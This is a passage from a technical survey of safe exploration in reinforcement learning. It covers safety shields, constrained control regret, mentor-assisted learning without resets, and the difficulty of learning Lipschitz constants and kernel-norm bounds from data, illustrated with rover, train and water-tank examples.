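Schiffer and Janson also ask how much the learner loses by being careful. Each step carries a penalty that grows with the position's distance from zero and the size of the control. They measure regret as the learner's extra penalty compared with the best controller in a comparison class that knows a and b.

The first algorithm works for noise with extreme values about as rare as a Gaussian's, or rarer. It explores around the initial controller for roughly T^(2/3) steps. Then it repeatedly estimates a and b, picks the controller that would be best if the estimates were right, and overrides any control that might break the constraint given the remaining error in the estimates. Its regret grows like T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. A second algorithm reduces this to √T if the noise is large enough to carry the system from one safety limit to the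 other reasonably often. For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, before constants and logarithms. Both algorithms satisfy the constraint on the expected position throughout, with high probability.

The faster rate is possible because safety corrections supply useful data. Suppose the learner uses u = −0.5x whenever that is safe. The expected next position is then (a − 0.5b)·x, which is 0.5x if a and b are both 1, but also if a is 0.75 and b is 0.5. No amount of data from this controller can separate the two cases. Near a safety limit, however, the learner has to choose a different control, and the two cases then lead to different expected next positions. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration".

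In a 2025 sequel, Schiffer and Janson achieve √T regret without requiring large noise. If the constraints often force corrections, the learner gets extra data from them. If they rarely do, the problem is almost the same as the unconstrained one, where √T was already known to be achievable. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, because it is the best possible rate even without safety constraints.

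The sequel compares the learner with controllers that use u = −K·x unless this would take the expected position out of bounds, in which case they aim for the nearest limit. Earlier work compared the learner only with controllers that use u = −K·x everywhere. If the noise is unbounded, the only safe controller of that kind aims for 0 at every step, so the earlier standard could be very easy to meet.

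These results cover systems with one position and one control. Schiffer and Janson expect many of them to extend to more dimensions, but they leave open whether the √T rate always carries over.

### A train that learns how well it can brake

A shield can also use a parametric model directly and permit more actions as the learner gains knowledge. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θ·u + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield uses a lower and an upper bound on θ, and an upper bound on φ.

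If the strongest braking command is −B, the train is certain to slow down at a rate of at least

b = θ_low·B − φ_high.

A train at speed v can therefore stop within a distance of v²/(2b). The shield permits an acceleration only if the train would still stop in time after the largest speed gain that the bounds allow before the next decision, even with the weakest braking.

Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. If θ is at least 0.5 and φ is at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.4 metres per second squared and the shield must reserve 500 metres for stopping. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ is at most 0.02, the rate rises to 0.88 and about 227 metres are enough.

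The train can estimate θ without braking hard. It measures its acceleration under two gentle commands and divides the difference in acceleration by the difference in command. Because the measurements are noisy, the method combines many of them into a bound that holds with a stated probability. The equation is linear, so gentle braking provides a certificate for emergency braking that the train has never tried. The certificate would not apply to a train whose brakes fade under heavy use, because that train does not satisfy the equation.

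Feng and colleagues have an expert prove, before the train runs, that the shield is safe for all values of the bounds. During operation, the shield only has to insert the latest values. They require that tighter bounds never turn a state that counted as safe into an unsafe one, because otherwise new information could leave the train without a safe action.

In another of their examples, the unknown is the slope of the track, which varies from place to place. The shield combines a Lipschitz bound with an overall limit on how much the slope can accelerate the train. This limit must be smaller than the braking rate, so that the brakes can slow the train everywhere.

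The train with unknown θ and φ needs a similar guarantee before it first moves. If the designers know only that θ is at least 0.1 and φ at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is zero. The shield then cannot let the train accelerate, because no distance is certain to be long enough for it to stop.

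## Asking a mentor instead of assuming

The shields for the tank and the train rely on bounds that engineers worked out beforehand. The designers could instead give the learner a mentor, an outside agent it can ask which action to take. For example, the rover could radio a geologist who has studied its surroundings, describe where it is and receive an action in reply.

One question in cell 0 lets the rover tell the two planets apart before it drives, because the mentor answers "east" on Firm and "stay" on Pit. The two-planet bound therefore no longer applies. A mentor can also save the rover on the collapsing ledge, as long as the answer arrives before the ledge gives way. Without a mentor, no learner could guarantee more than a 10% chance of surviving there with ten directions.

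### Deciding when to ask

A rover that asks its mentor at every step is as safe as the mentor, but it needs the mentor's attention forever. If it asks less often, it must sometimes act on its own in places it has never asked about. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call help alone "insufficient" because the rover also needs some way to decide when to ask.

In a world of ten cells, the rover could ask once in each cell and remember the answers. But a learner in the real world will probably never see exactly the same situation twice. If the answer in one cell gives no information about any other, the class contains, for every new cell, two planets that differ only in which action is safe there, so the rover has to ask in every new cell. To ask less often, it needs an assumption that lets it judge which new situations are familiar enough for an old answer to apply.

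### The chance of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell build such an assumption into a model of learning in which a catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. At each step t, the learner observes an input xₜ that describes its situation. It then picks an action yₜ or asks the mentor, in which case it takes the mentor's action m(xₜ). The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the probability that action y in situation x avoids a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The learner's chance of getting through all T steps is therefore the product

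μ₁(x₁, y₁) · μ₂(x₂, y₂) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T).

In this model, regret is the mentor's chance of survival on the same inputs minus the learner's. If the mentor would have a 99% chance of surviving and the learner has a 95% chance, the regret is 4 percentage points. As the number of steps T grows, both the expected regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor must tend to zero. This requirement on regret is much stricter than the usual no-regret condition, which limits only the average loss per step and would allow one certain catastrophe in a million steps.

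The learner never observes the payoffs, so everything it learns comes from the mentor's answers.

The assumption that connects one situation to another is called local generalisation. There is a constant L such that, for any two situations x and x′ a distance d(x, x′) apart,

| μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · d(x, x′).

Both payoffs are for situation x. The first is for the action the mentor would choose there, and the second is for the action the mentor would choose in x′. Suppose L is 0.02 per metre and the mentor said "east" for a point half a metre away. If the rover now drives east without asking, its risk on this step is at most 1 percentage point higher than if it had asked.

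SafeMDP's Lipschitz certificates needed a similar limit on how fast firmness could change. Local generalisation requires less, since it only covers actions that the mentor would choose nearby. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that local generalisation holds, with twice the Lipschitz constant, if the payoff of every action is Lipschitz continuous and the mentor always picks the best action.

### Why occasional questions can fail

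Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, even with local generalisation, a learner's worst-case expected regret tends to 1, the maximum, if the share of steps on which it asks the mentor a question tends to zero. In that worst case, the learner almost certainly does not survive, although the mentor is certain to.

The construction uses two actions and a strip of length 1, divided into f equal sections. At each step, the learner is at a random point on the strip. In each section, a separate coin toss determines which action is perfectly safe. The other action is harmless at the section's borders but becomes riskier towards the middle, where it causes a catastrophe with probability L/(2f).

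This satisfies local generalisation because the risk of taking the wrong action at any point is L times the distance to the nearest border, and every place where the mentor would choose that action lies beyond a border.

Suppose L is 1, the run lasts a million steps, and the learner asks 100 questions. With 10,000 sections, it gets no information about at least 99% of them, and in those it picks the wrong action half the time on average. A wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so after about 495,000 of them, the learner's chance of having survived is about 1 in 240,000.

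The number of sections can't be too large or too small. With a million sections, each wrong action would carry so little risk that a learner that was wrong at every step would still have about a 78% chance of survival. With only 100, the learner could ask once in each section and never be wrong. Plaut, Zhu and Russell set the number of sections, f, to the square root of the product of the number of questions and the number of steps, which is 10,000 here.

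Knowing L and all the inputs in advance would not help the learner, because it still would not know the results of the coin tosses. No single action in this example is very dangerous, unlike driving east on Pit. The learner fails because it repeats small mistakes it cannot notice.

### Mentors with simple policies

In the construction, the mentor's advice can change at every section boundary, and longer runs need more sections. The learner can do much better if the advice follows a simpler pattern.

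Suppose the mentor chooses one action up to some boundary on the strip and the other action beyond it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm for this case. For a run of a million steps, it can divide the strip into 10,000 intervals, ask the first time it lands in each one, and repeat the answer on later visits. Once it has used an interval 100 times, it splits the interval in half and asks again when it first lands in the half that has no answer yet. Only an interval that contains the boundary can mislead it. If the mentor's advice is constant on each of K stretches and the algorithm starts with intervals of length 1/g, the regret after T steps is at most

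2 · L · K · T / g².

With L = 1 and K = 2, this comes to 4%. The algorithm queries the mentor at most 50,000 times, or once every 20 steps on average.

Their main theorem covers inputs of any dimension, as long as the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the learner knows and that isn't too complex. They measure complexity in two standard ways for policies that choose between two actions.

The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of actions. Suppose the boundary policies choose "right" before the boundary and "left" after it. The class can produce either action at any single point inside the strip. But given two points, no policy chooses "left" at the nearer one and "right" at the farther one, so the VC dimension is 1. For the strip with 10,000 sections, the VC dimension is 10,000.

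The Littlestone dimension of a policy class is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force any learner to make in a prediction game. The opponent shows the learner one input at a time, and the learner predicts the mentor's action. The opponent may declare any prediction wrong, as long as some policy in the class still fits all the answers. The dimension is infinite for the boundary policies, because the opponent can always pick the middle of the interval where the boundary may still lie.

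An opponent cannot do this if the inputs are smooth, meaning the opponent chooses only a probability distribution for each input, and that distribution cannot be too concentrated. With smoothness σ, the probability of landing in any region is at most 1/σ times the region's share of the space. If σ is 0.1 and the boundary must lie within a stretch covering 0.1% of the strip, the next input has at most a 1% chance of falling there.

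The theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension or both a finite VC dimension and smooth inputs. Under either condition, the expected regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question tend to zero. The same conditions make ordinary online learning possible when no mistake is catastrophic.

The algorithm combines an ordinary learning method, Hedge, with a check for unfamiliar situations. Hedge gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that predicted the answer wrongly. Before the learner takes the action Hedge proposes, it finds the nearest situation in which the mentor told it to take that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the learner asks the mentor.

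Hedge limits how often the learner departs from the mentor's policy, and the check limits how much each departure can reduce the learner's chance of survival. If L is 0.1 per metre and the distance limit is 0.01 m, 50 departures reduce that chance by at most 50 · 0.1 · 0.01 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

Without local generalisation, each departure could be fatal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that asking the mentor occasionally is then not enough, even if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are smooth.

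### Earning a reward without resets

A learner in this model only has to survive. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether a learner could also earn a high reward in an MDP with irreversible moves, without resets and while asking its mentor fewer and fewer questions. The 2026 journal version of *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* shows that it can.

Plaut and colleagues run the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting state and define regret as the difference in expected total reward. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the learner's regret is T − 1, so the measure includes the effect of choosing between them. Local generalisation now applies to the dynamics. If the learner is in state s and copies the mentor's action from a nearby state s′, the probabilities of the next states may differ from those under the mentor's own action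 in s by at most L times the distance between s and s′.

The proof consists of three reductions, which turn an ordinary prediction method into a learner for this problem:

1. The ordinary method sees the correct action after every step. Plaut and colleagues let it learn only from about k questions, asked at random over T steps. Its expected number of mistakes is then at most T/k times what it would be over k steps with full feedback. For a policy class with a Littlestone dimension of 5, a million steps and 100,000 questions, this gives at most 50 mistakes.
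2. They add the check for unfamiliar situations, so that each remaining mistake adds little risk.
3. They prove that a learner guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this way also earns nearly as much as its mentor. Its regret in the MDP is at most T + 1 times the total risk that its mistakes add.

The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. The learner never sees payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and the bound on added risk holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. These include functions that give the chance of moving to a particular set of states, which Plaut and colleagues use to show that the learner's states stay statistically close to the mentor's. The factor T + 1 appears because a wrong move can lose the reward from all the remaining steps. If the total added risk tends to zero, so does the regret per step.

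Both the regret and the number of questions grow at most like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to constant and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The table illustrates this bound without those factors.

| Dimensions | Questions as a share of a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

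The number of questions grows quickly with dimension because the learner needs an earlier answer close to almost every state it visits. Halving the distance between answers takes about twice as many questions on a line but about 1,000 times as many in ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for environments in which the learner can recover from every mistake, so irreversible moves are not the cause of this growth.

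Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It must build a large finite approximation of the policy class, which takes a lot of computation, and for large n its bounds are "only barely sublinear". They suggest that data collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions the algorithm asks the mentor.

### Whether the learner starts without prior knowledge

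Plaut and colleagues write that they assume "no prior knowledge of the environment", and their learner does start without a model of the transitions, a list of unsafe states or a value for L. But it is given a class of policies that contains the mentor's, it can measure how far a new state is from earlier ones, and its guarantee depends on local generalisation.

The guarantee also depends on the quality of the mentor. Suppose a third planet has a pit to the east, and the mentor mistakenly answers "east". The rover asks, follows the advice and falls in. Its regret is zero because the mentor would have fallen in as well. To promise safety as well as low regret, the designers must rule out this planet, which means assuming something about an action the rover has never tried. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it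 may be better to avoid an application for which no such mentor exists.

A competent mentor thus provides the safe start, and local generalisation and the known policy class provide transfer. The two-planet proof still holds, but the designers no longer need to describe the dangers themselves.

Plaut and colleagues argue that access to a mentor is a natural complement to the usual assumptions, such as resets or the ability to recover from every error, which may not hold when the stakes are high. They think it especially suits systems that already work alongside people, such as an autonomous car with a backup driver. Knowledge of the policy class is a standard assumption in online learning. Plaut and colleagues also regard the ability to transfer knowledge between similar situations as fundamental to intelligence, citing research in psychology and education.

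The defence of local generalisation relies on the freedom to choose how to describe a situation. On an X-ray, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, local generalisation might fail for a description that treats size as a single number, but a better description would place the two spots far apart. The learner needs only the distance to the nearest relevant earlier case, not the description itself. Knowing this distance amounts to recognising when a situation is unfamiliar.

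This makes the assumption more flexible but harder to satisfy in practice. Any dangerous environment can be described so that local generalisation holds, by placing situations that call for different actions far apart. But a learner can measure these distances only if it can already tell such situations apart, which the rover cannot do on Firm and Pit. Plaut and colleagues concede that their algorithm needs perfect distances, and that recognising unfamiliar inputs perfectly is still a major open problem.

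The learner does not need to know L, but a safety certificate for a run of a given length still requires a known limit on L. In the example with the boundary on the strip, the bound on regret is 4% if L is 1 but 100% if L is 25. The learner makes the same queries in both cases and never sees a payoff, so it cannot determine which bound applies. The theorem guarantees that regret becomes small in long enough runs, but the required length cannot be calculated without a limit on L.

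Kosoy (2019) writes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that a learner cannot avoid traps without prior knowledge, but that this knowledge already exists for any task a person can do. The problem is getting it into the algorithm. Designers can write it as a formal specification, or a human adviser can supply it while the learner is running. The second option is attractive when the knowledge is partly intuitive.

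### Other ways of using help

Kosoy's learner can let its adviser make a decision. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), Maillard, Mann and colleagues let the learner request trial runs of a policy it specifies. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, and they propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor.

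| Method | Environments | Bayesian prior | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Infinitely many states, with a distance between them | None | Average regret against the mentor and share of questions tend to zero |
| Kosoy | Finitely many states | Finite list of hypotheses | Nearly optimal reward for a patient enough learner, with few delegations |
| Maillard and colleagues | Finitely many states | None | Regret of order √T, with about log T steps of trial runs, in a large class of MDPs |
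| Cohen, Catt and Hutter | Any computable environment | Beliefs about environments and mentors | Eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same situation |

Each hypothesis on Kosoy's list describes both the environment and how the adviser behaves in it. She assumes the adviser is "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run, and that in every state it takes an optimal action with probability above ε. The learner takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it has not ruled out, the adviser might take that action. A sane adviser never enters a trap, so such an action is safe whichever of these hypotheses is true.

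Suppose again that the rover earns more on firm ground further east than in cell 0, and nothing in the pit. In Firm, a sane adviser drives east with probability at least ε at each step, and in Pit it never does, so the rover starts by delegating. If the adviser drives east, the rover can rule out Pit. If ε is 10% and the adviser has stayed put 44 times in a row, a rover that initially considered both planets equally likely now gives Firm a probability below 1%. Kosoy's algorithm drops hypotheses that fall below a chosen threshold, and her bound allows for the risk of dropping the true one.

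The adviser can be mediocre. If no action is a trap, even an adviser that acts at random can be sane. A learner that always delegated to such an adviser would earn little, but Kosoy's algorithm learns to do better than its adviser. If γ is the factor by which the learner discounts each later step, the bound on its loss per step shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) as γ approaches 1, but grows roughly like N^1.5 with the number of hypotheses N. With 100 hypotheses, the bound is informative only if the learner's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly a trillion steps or more, ignoring other constants.

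The trial runs that Maillard and colleagues use differ from a mentor's help because the learner chooses the policy and receives observations instead of advice. If the rover could test "east" from cell 0 without suffering the result, it could tell Firm from Pit without a competent mentor. But someone must provide the trial, for example with an accurate simulator. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that the results also depend on a number that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret and the number of trial runs grow in proportion to T.

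Mentee uses the broadest model class of the four. It starts with a prior over all computable environments and another over possible mentor policies, which must include the real mentor's policy. Both priors have finite entropy, so the agent has only a limited amount to learn. For example, a belief spread evenly over 1,000 environments has an entropy of about 10 bits.

At each step, Mentee calculates how much it would expect to learn by watching the mentor for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, its chance of deferring tends to zero, because otherwise it would eventually gain more information than is available. They also prove that its expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would earn from the same point.

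Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee can hold for an agent at the bottom of a pit. When Mentee does not defer to the mentor, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs. If it considers a pit to the east unlikely enough, it may drive east without asking. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that they cannot guarantee Mentee's overall safety. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but a wrong generalisation could still destroy it while it pursues reward.

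Mentee was tested in a simulated 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also received more than its mentor, although it deferred to the mentor on only about 7% of steps.

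## Whether the assumptions can be learned or checked from data

Every learner described so far relies on something its designers supplied, such as a Lipschitz constant, a range for an unknown number or a competent mentor. The designers would need to supply less if the rover could learn these things itself.

But the rover learns by driving, and that driving has to be safe too. Suppose it needs a Lipschitz constant L before it can certify a move as safe. It has to visit new ground to measure L, but it cannot certify those visits until it knows L. A second assumption, such as a limit on how fast the slope changes, could make the visits safe, but the rover would face the same problem in learning that limit.

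The two-planet argument applies at every level of this regress. Suppose L is 2 on one planet and 20 on another, and the two look the same until the rover enters a pit that exists only on the second. A rover that is certain to be safe on both can never find out which one it is on. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) rejects methods that estimate L from data because, where no violation is acceptable, the measurements used for the estimate must already be safe.

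### A hole between two readings

The difficulty remains even if someone else collects the data at no risk. Suppose a drone has dropped probes every 25 cm along a 10-metre strip, and all 41 probes read a firmness of exactly 1.0. These readings fit a uniform plain, where L is 0. They also fit a plain with one hole, where the firmness at position x is

r(x) = 1 − 20 · max(0, 0.1 − |x − 5.125|).

| Position (m) | Uniform plain | Plain with a hole |
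|---|---|---|
| 5.000 (probe) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5.025 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5.075 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 5.125 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 5.175 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 5.225 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5.250 (probe) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The firmness is below the safety threshold of 0 over a 10 cm stretch, and its Lipschitz constant L is 20 per metre. If the probes were 12.5 cm apart, a hole half as wide and twice as steep, with an L of 40 per metre, would still fit between two of them. Any finite set of readings gives a lower bound on L, the steepest slope between any two readings, but no upper bound.

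*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) also states that data cannot give an upper bound on L unless every input is sampled. It instead constructs a lower confidence bound and suggests choosing a low confidence level, so that the result is more likely to overestimate L. However, a lower confidence bound only limits how often the estimate is too high, and a safe learner needs a limit on how often it is too low.

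Strongin's classical estimate multiplies the steepest observed slope by a chosen factor. On the strip that slope is 0, so the estimate is also 0. Yang and colleagues, who call the Lipschitz constant critical prior knowledge for their method, suggest estimating it from an existing dataset. The designers repeatedly draw a batch of pairs, record the steepest slope in each batch, and fit a distribution with an upper end point to these maxima. They use the end point as their estimate of L. This estimate can exceed the steepest slope in the data, but the method cannot detect the hole, because no pair includes a point inside it.

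### What a limit on curvature adds

Suppose the designers also know that the slope changes by at most K per metre. With K = 8 and equal readings 25 cm apart, the slope between two probes is at most 8 · 0.25/2 = 1 per metre, and the firmness falls by at most 8 · 0.25²/8, or about 0.06, below the readings. So L is at most 1, and the whole strip is safe.

Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, study how much data such an estimate needs. The bound appears in detail in a thesis by Huang (2023), *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*. It concerns functions on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length M, whose second derivatives are at most K. Even with exact readings, a method that estimates L to within ε for all such functions needs at least

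(M · K / (20 · ε))ᵈ

samples, if it uses ordinary straight-line distance. With M = 10, K = 8 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 40 samples in one dimension, 1,600 in two and about 4.1 billion in six.

Huang and his co-authors also give an algorithm that needs a number of samples of the same order. It divides the space into small cells, fits a linear function to the readings in each cell, and takes the steepest of these functions. In two dimensions, halving ε multiplies the required number of samples by 4 if the readings are exact, but by about 64 if they contain Gaussian noise.

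These figures are for a method that can sample anywhere, including inside the pits. The regress also continues, because K is as hard to learn as L was. If the sides of the hole meet in a rounded bottom 2 cm wide, with similarly rounded edges at the top, K is about 2,000. The hole still fits between the probes, so the readings cannot rule out that value either.

### Kernel norms that users cannot supply

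Fiedler and colleagues found a similar problem in safe Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best setting of a machine or medical treatment without ever trying one whose value is below a safety threshold. Like SafeMDP, the standard SafeOpt algorithm uses a Gaussian process and needs an upper bound B on the kernel norm.

Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a value for the norm bound B from realistic prior knowledge. For many kernels, the norm gives extra weight to rapid oscillations, but an engineer can't use this to decide whether B should be 5 or 50. Numerical methods generally give only lower bounds on the norm. Guessing a very large B is unreliable because users cannot judge what counts as large, and too large a B can stop the algorithm from exploring at all.

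As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, all earlier implementations replaced the multiplier from the safety theorem with a fixed number such as 2. To test how much this matters, they generated 100 functions with a kernel norm of exactly 10 and ran each method 10,000 times on every function. For methods that used the theorem's multiplier, the permitted failure probability was 1%.

| Method | Runs that did not start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function |
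|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, fixed multiplier of 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% |

With B = 2.5, more than one run in eight was unsafe on one function, although the theorem guarantees at most 1% for every function. Someone who checked only the average across functions, 0.86%, might conclude that the bound was good enough.

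The last row shows the remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). LoSBO uses a known L and a known limit on measurement error to certify settings as safe, with the same formula as for the rover with the firmness probe. The Gaussian process only chooses which certified setting to try next, so a badly chosen kernel can slow the search down but cannot make it unsafe. However, LoSBO has no guarantee that it explores well, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores poorly in some unusual cases.

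LoSBO's perfect safety record also depends on how the researchers set L. They computed the steepest slope of each test function on a fine grid and added 10%, which users who don't know the function cannot do.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) similarly objects that LoSBO's two bounds are also unknown, and that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a kernel norm. It instead overestimates the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. An earlier method, *PACSBO* (2024), also estimates the norm from data and assumes only that it is finite, meaning that the function belongs to the kernel's space. By contrast, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that typical engineering knowledge cannot yet provide a norm bound, so nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms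 are safe in practice.

Data alone can't give an upper bound on the true function's norm, because adding a function that is zero at every measured point can make the norm arbitrarily large without changing the data. Any guarantee for an estimated norm therefore needs a further assumption about which functions are likely to occur.

### Knowledge from outside the learner's own run

The regress stops if the knowledge comes from somewhere other than the learner's own exploration. Each source brings in an assumption of its own.

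Physical laws and engineering limits are often the strongest source of prior assumptions. A pump of a given power can raise only a limited amount of water per second, whatever the learner does. Engineers know this from experiments on other equipment, including some that broke some of that equipment. They still have to assume that the law covers the present system and that the pump and pipes match the drawings.

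Offline data can come from earlier operation of the same system, though collecting the data also carried risks. Wendl and colleagues describe how a learner can fit a model to such data and then penalise policies for leaving the region the data cover. This approach assumes that the system still behaves as it did during the recording, and that the model's error limits hold between the recorded points, where there could be a hazard.

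With a simulator, the assumption is a limit on the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between the simulated and the real next state. Wendl and colleagues assume a limit for every state and action. If the simulator predicts that a car stops after 3.0 m and the limit is 0.2 m, the real car stops after 2.8 to 3.2 m. But the gap is itself an unknown function, so measuring a gap of 5 cm in a thousand situations gives no upper limit for the others, just as the probes gave no upper limit on L.

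Designers who have expendable copies can deliberately risk some of them, as the agency could when it used some of its hundred rovers to map the pits. The map helps later rovers only if the ground stays the same, and it won't if each crossing weakens a thin crust. If failures are random, for example because of manufacturing faults, all 459 rovers in a test must survive before the designers can be 99% confident that at most 1% of such rovers would fail it. This result applies to the remaining rover only if it resembles the tested ones and faces the same conditions.

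The designers can also treat the new environment as one of many from a common distribution. Suppose they know the exact L of 99 fully surveyed sites. If the new site is an independent draw from the same distribution, the chance that its L is larger than all 99 is at most 1%. The largest of the 99 values is therefore a probable upper bound on the new site's L, and it doesn't require a limit on curvature. But like a Bayesian guarantee, the 1% is only an average over sites, and it no longer applies if the mission picks the new site for its unusual cliffs.

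### Learning which moves are irreversible

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to learn from experience which actions an agent cannot undo. If two situations always occur in the same order, the way a glass is whole before it is broken, the step between them is probably irreversible.

One method takes pairs of observations from recorded runs, shuffles each pair, and trains a neural network to predict which observation came first. If the network predicts the order with high confidence, the method treats the transition as irreversible. A second network learns to estimate how reversible each action is. A filter then rejects any action whose estimate is below a threshold and draws another from the agent's policy.

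The theory behind the filter compares two quantities. The first, φ, is the probability that the agent ever returns to state s after taking action a there, if it follows the policy that produced the recorded runs. The second, φ̄, comes from runs that contain both s and the state s′ that follows the action. It is the probability that, for a randomly chosen visit to each, s comes after s′. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

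φ̄ ≥ φ/2.

If φ̄ is 0.05, the policy therefore returns to s at most 10% of the time.

Another policy might still return. To cover all policies, they assume the recorded policy takes every action in every state with probability above some ρ. If an agent can undo an action within K steps, φ̄ is then at least ρᴷ/2. In the puzzle game Sokoban, they show a push against a wall that takes 17 moves to undo. With ρ = 5%, φ̄ would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻²³ to rule out a return within 17 moves.

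Under both results, a low φ̄ can reveal an action that is hard to undo, but neither shows that an action with a high φ̄ is reversible. Suppose a rover starts in cell B. From B it moves to cell A half the time and otherwise falls into a pit it can't leave. From A it always moves back to B. One possible run is B, A, B, A, B, pit. If we pair each visit to A with each visit to B, A comes second in half of the pairs, as it does in every run that includes A. So φ̄ is ½ for the move from A to B, although the rover has only a 50% chance of returning to A. φ̄ would be the same if there were no pit and the rover moved between A and B forever.

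Grinsztajn and colleagues define φ̄ only for states that occur in the same run, so it may not exist for an untried action. For example, a rover that has never left cell 0 has no run that contains cell 1. A network would still output a number for "east", but nothing in the theory supports that number.

The method can also confuse the agent's habits with the environment's dynamics. If an agent always visits one place before another, the network may classify the move between them as irreversible even if the agent could go back. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore assume that the agent's policy changes over time and stays somewhat random.

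In their grid world Turf, the agent spoils grass by walking on it. With the filter, a learner reached its goal without spoiling any grass during training. In another test, an agent that chose its actions at random balanced a pole almost indefinitely with the filter on. In both cases, the researchers had first trained the networks on runs of a random policy without the filter, which lasted only 20 steps on average in the pole test. These experiments support using accident data from a simulator to prevent later accidents, but they do not show that a learner can obtain such data safely.

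### When an assumption is false

Suppose the shield for the hot water tank assumes an inflow of at most 2 litres per second, but pressure surges sometimes raise it to 3. The abstraction then omits a transition that the real tank can make, so the certificate no longer applies to the tank.

If a surge raises the level from 50 to 53 in one second while nothing flows out, a monitor that compares every step with the model detects the model's error before any harm occurs, because the model rules out such a rise. If the same surge comes when the valve is open and the level is 97, the tank overflows, and the overflow is the first sign of the error. The second case becomes more likely if the learner discovers that keeping the tank nearly full saves energy.

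An early warning helps only if the learner still has a safe way to continue. With an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, the learner can safely open the valve only when the level is 90 or below. If the level is 53, it can continue under a corrected shield. But if it has just opened the valve at 93, as the old shield allowed, up to 9 litres could flow in before it can close the valve.

Measurements can also reveal early that a Lipschitz constant is too low. With L = 2 and measurement errors of up to 0.1, two readings taken 0.25 m apart can differ by at most 0.7. If the rover reads 2.0 and then 1.2 while still on firm ground, the difference of 0.8 shows that L is too low. The hole in the strip gives no such warning, and neither do train brakes that work normally in gentle tests and fade only in an emergency.

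Measurement errors can also cause false alarms. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a safe setting close to the threshold may produce a reading below it. They suggest doubling the allowance for measurement error if such an alarm would trigger a costly emergency stop, although this makes the learner more cautious.

If a rover drives east in Firm, there is at least one possible planet on which its monitor will not detect a false assumption in time for it to stop safely. Otherwise, the rover would be safe in every environment, because the certificate would cover those where the assumptions are true and the rover would stop in time in the rest. It would then be safe in Pit, so by the two-planet bound it would never drive east in Firm.

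### Assumptions that people can inspect

Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety should rest only on assumptions that practitioners can interpret and relate to their knowledge of the field. Engineers often have grounds to estimate how fast a quantity can change, which is what a Lipschitz bound limits, but they have no comparable experience with kernel norms. Fiedler and colleagues do not claim that anyone can prove a Lipschitz bound from data.

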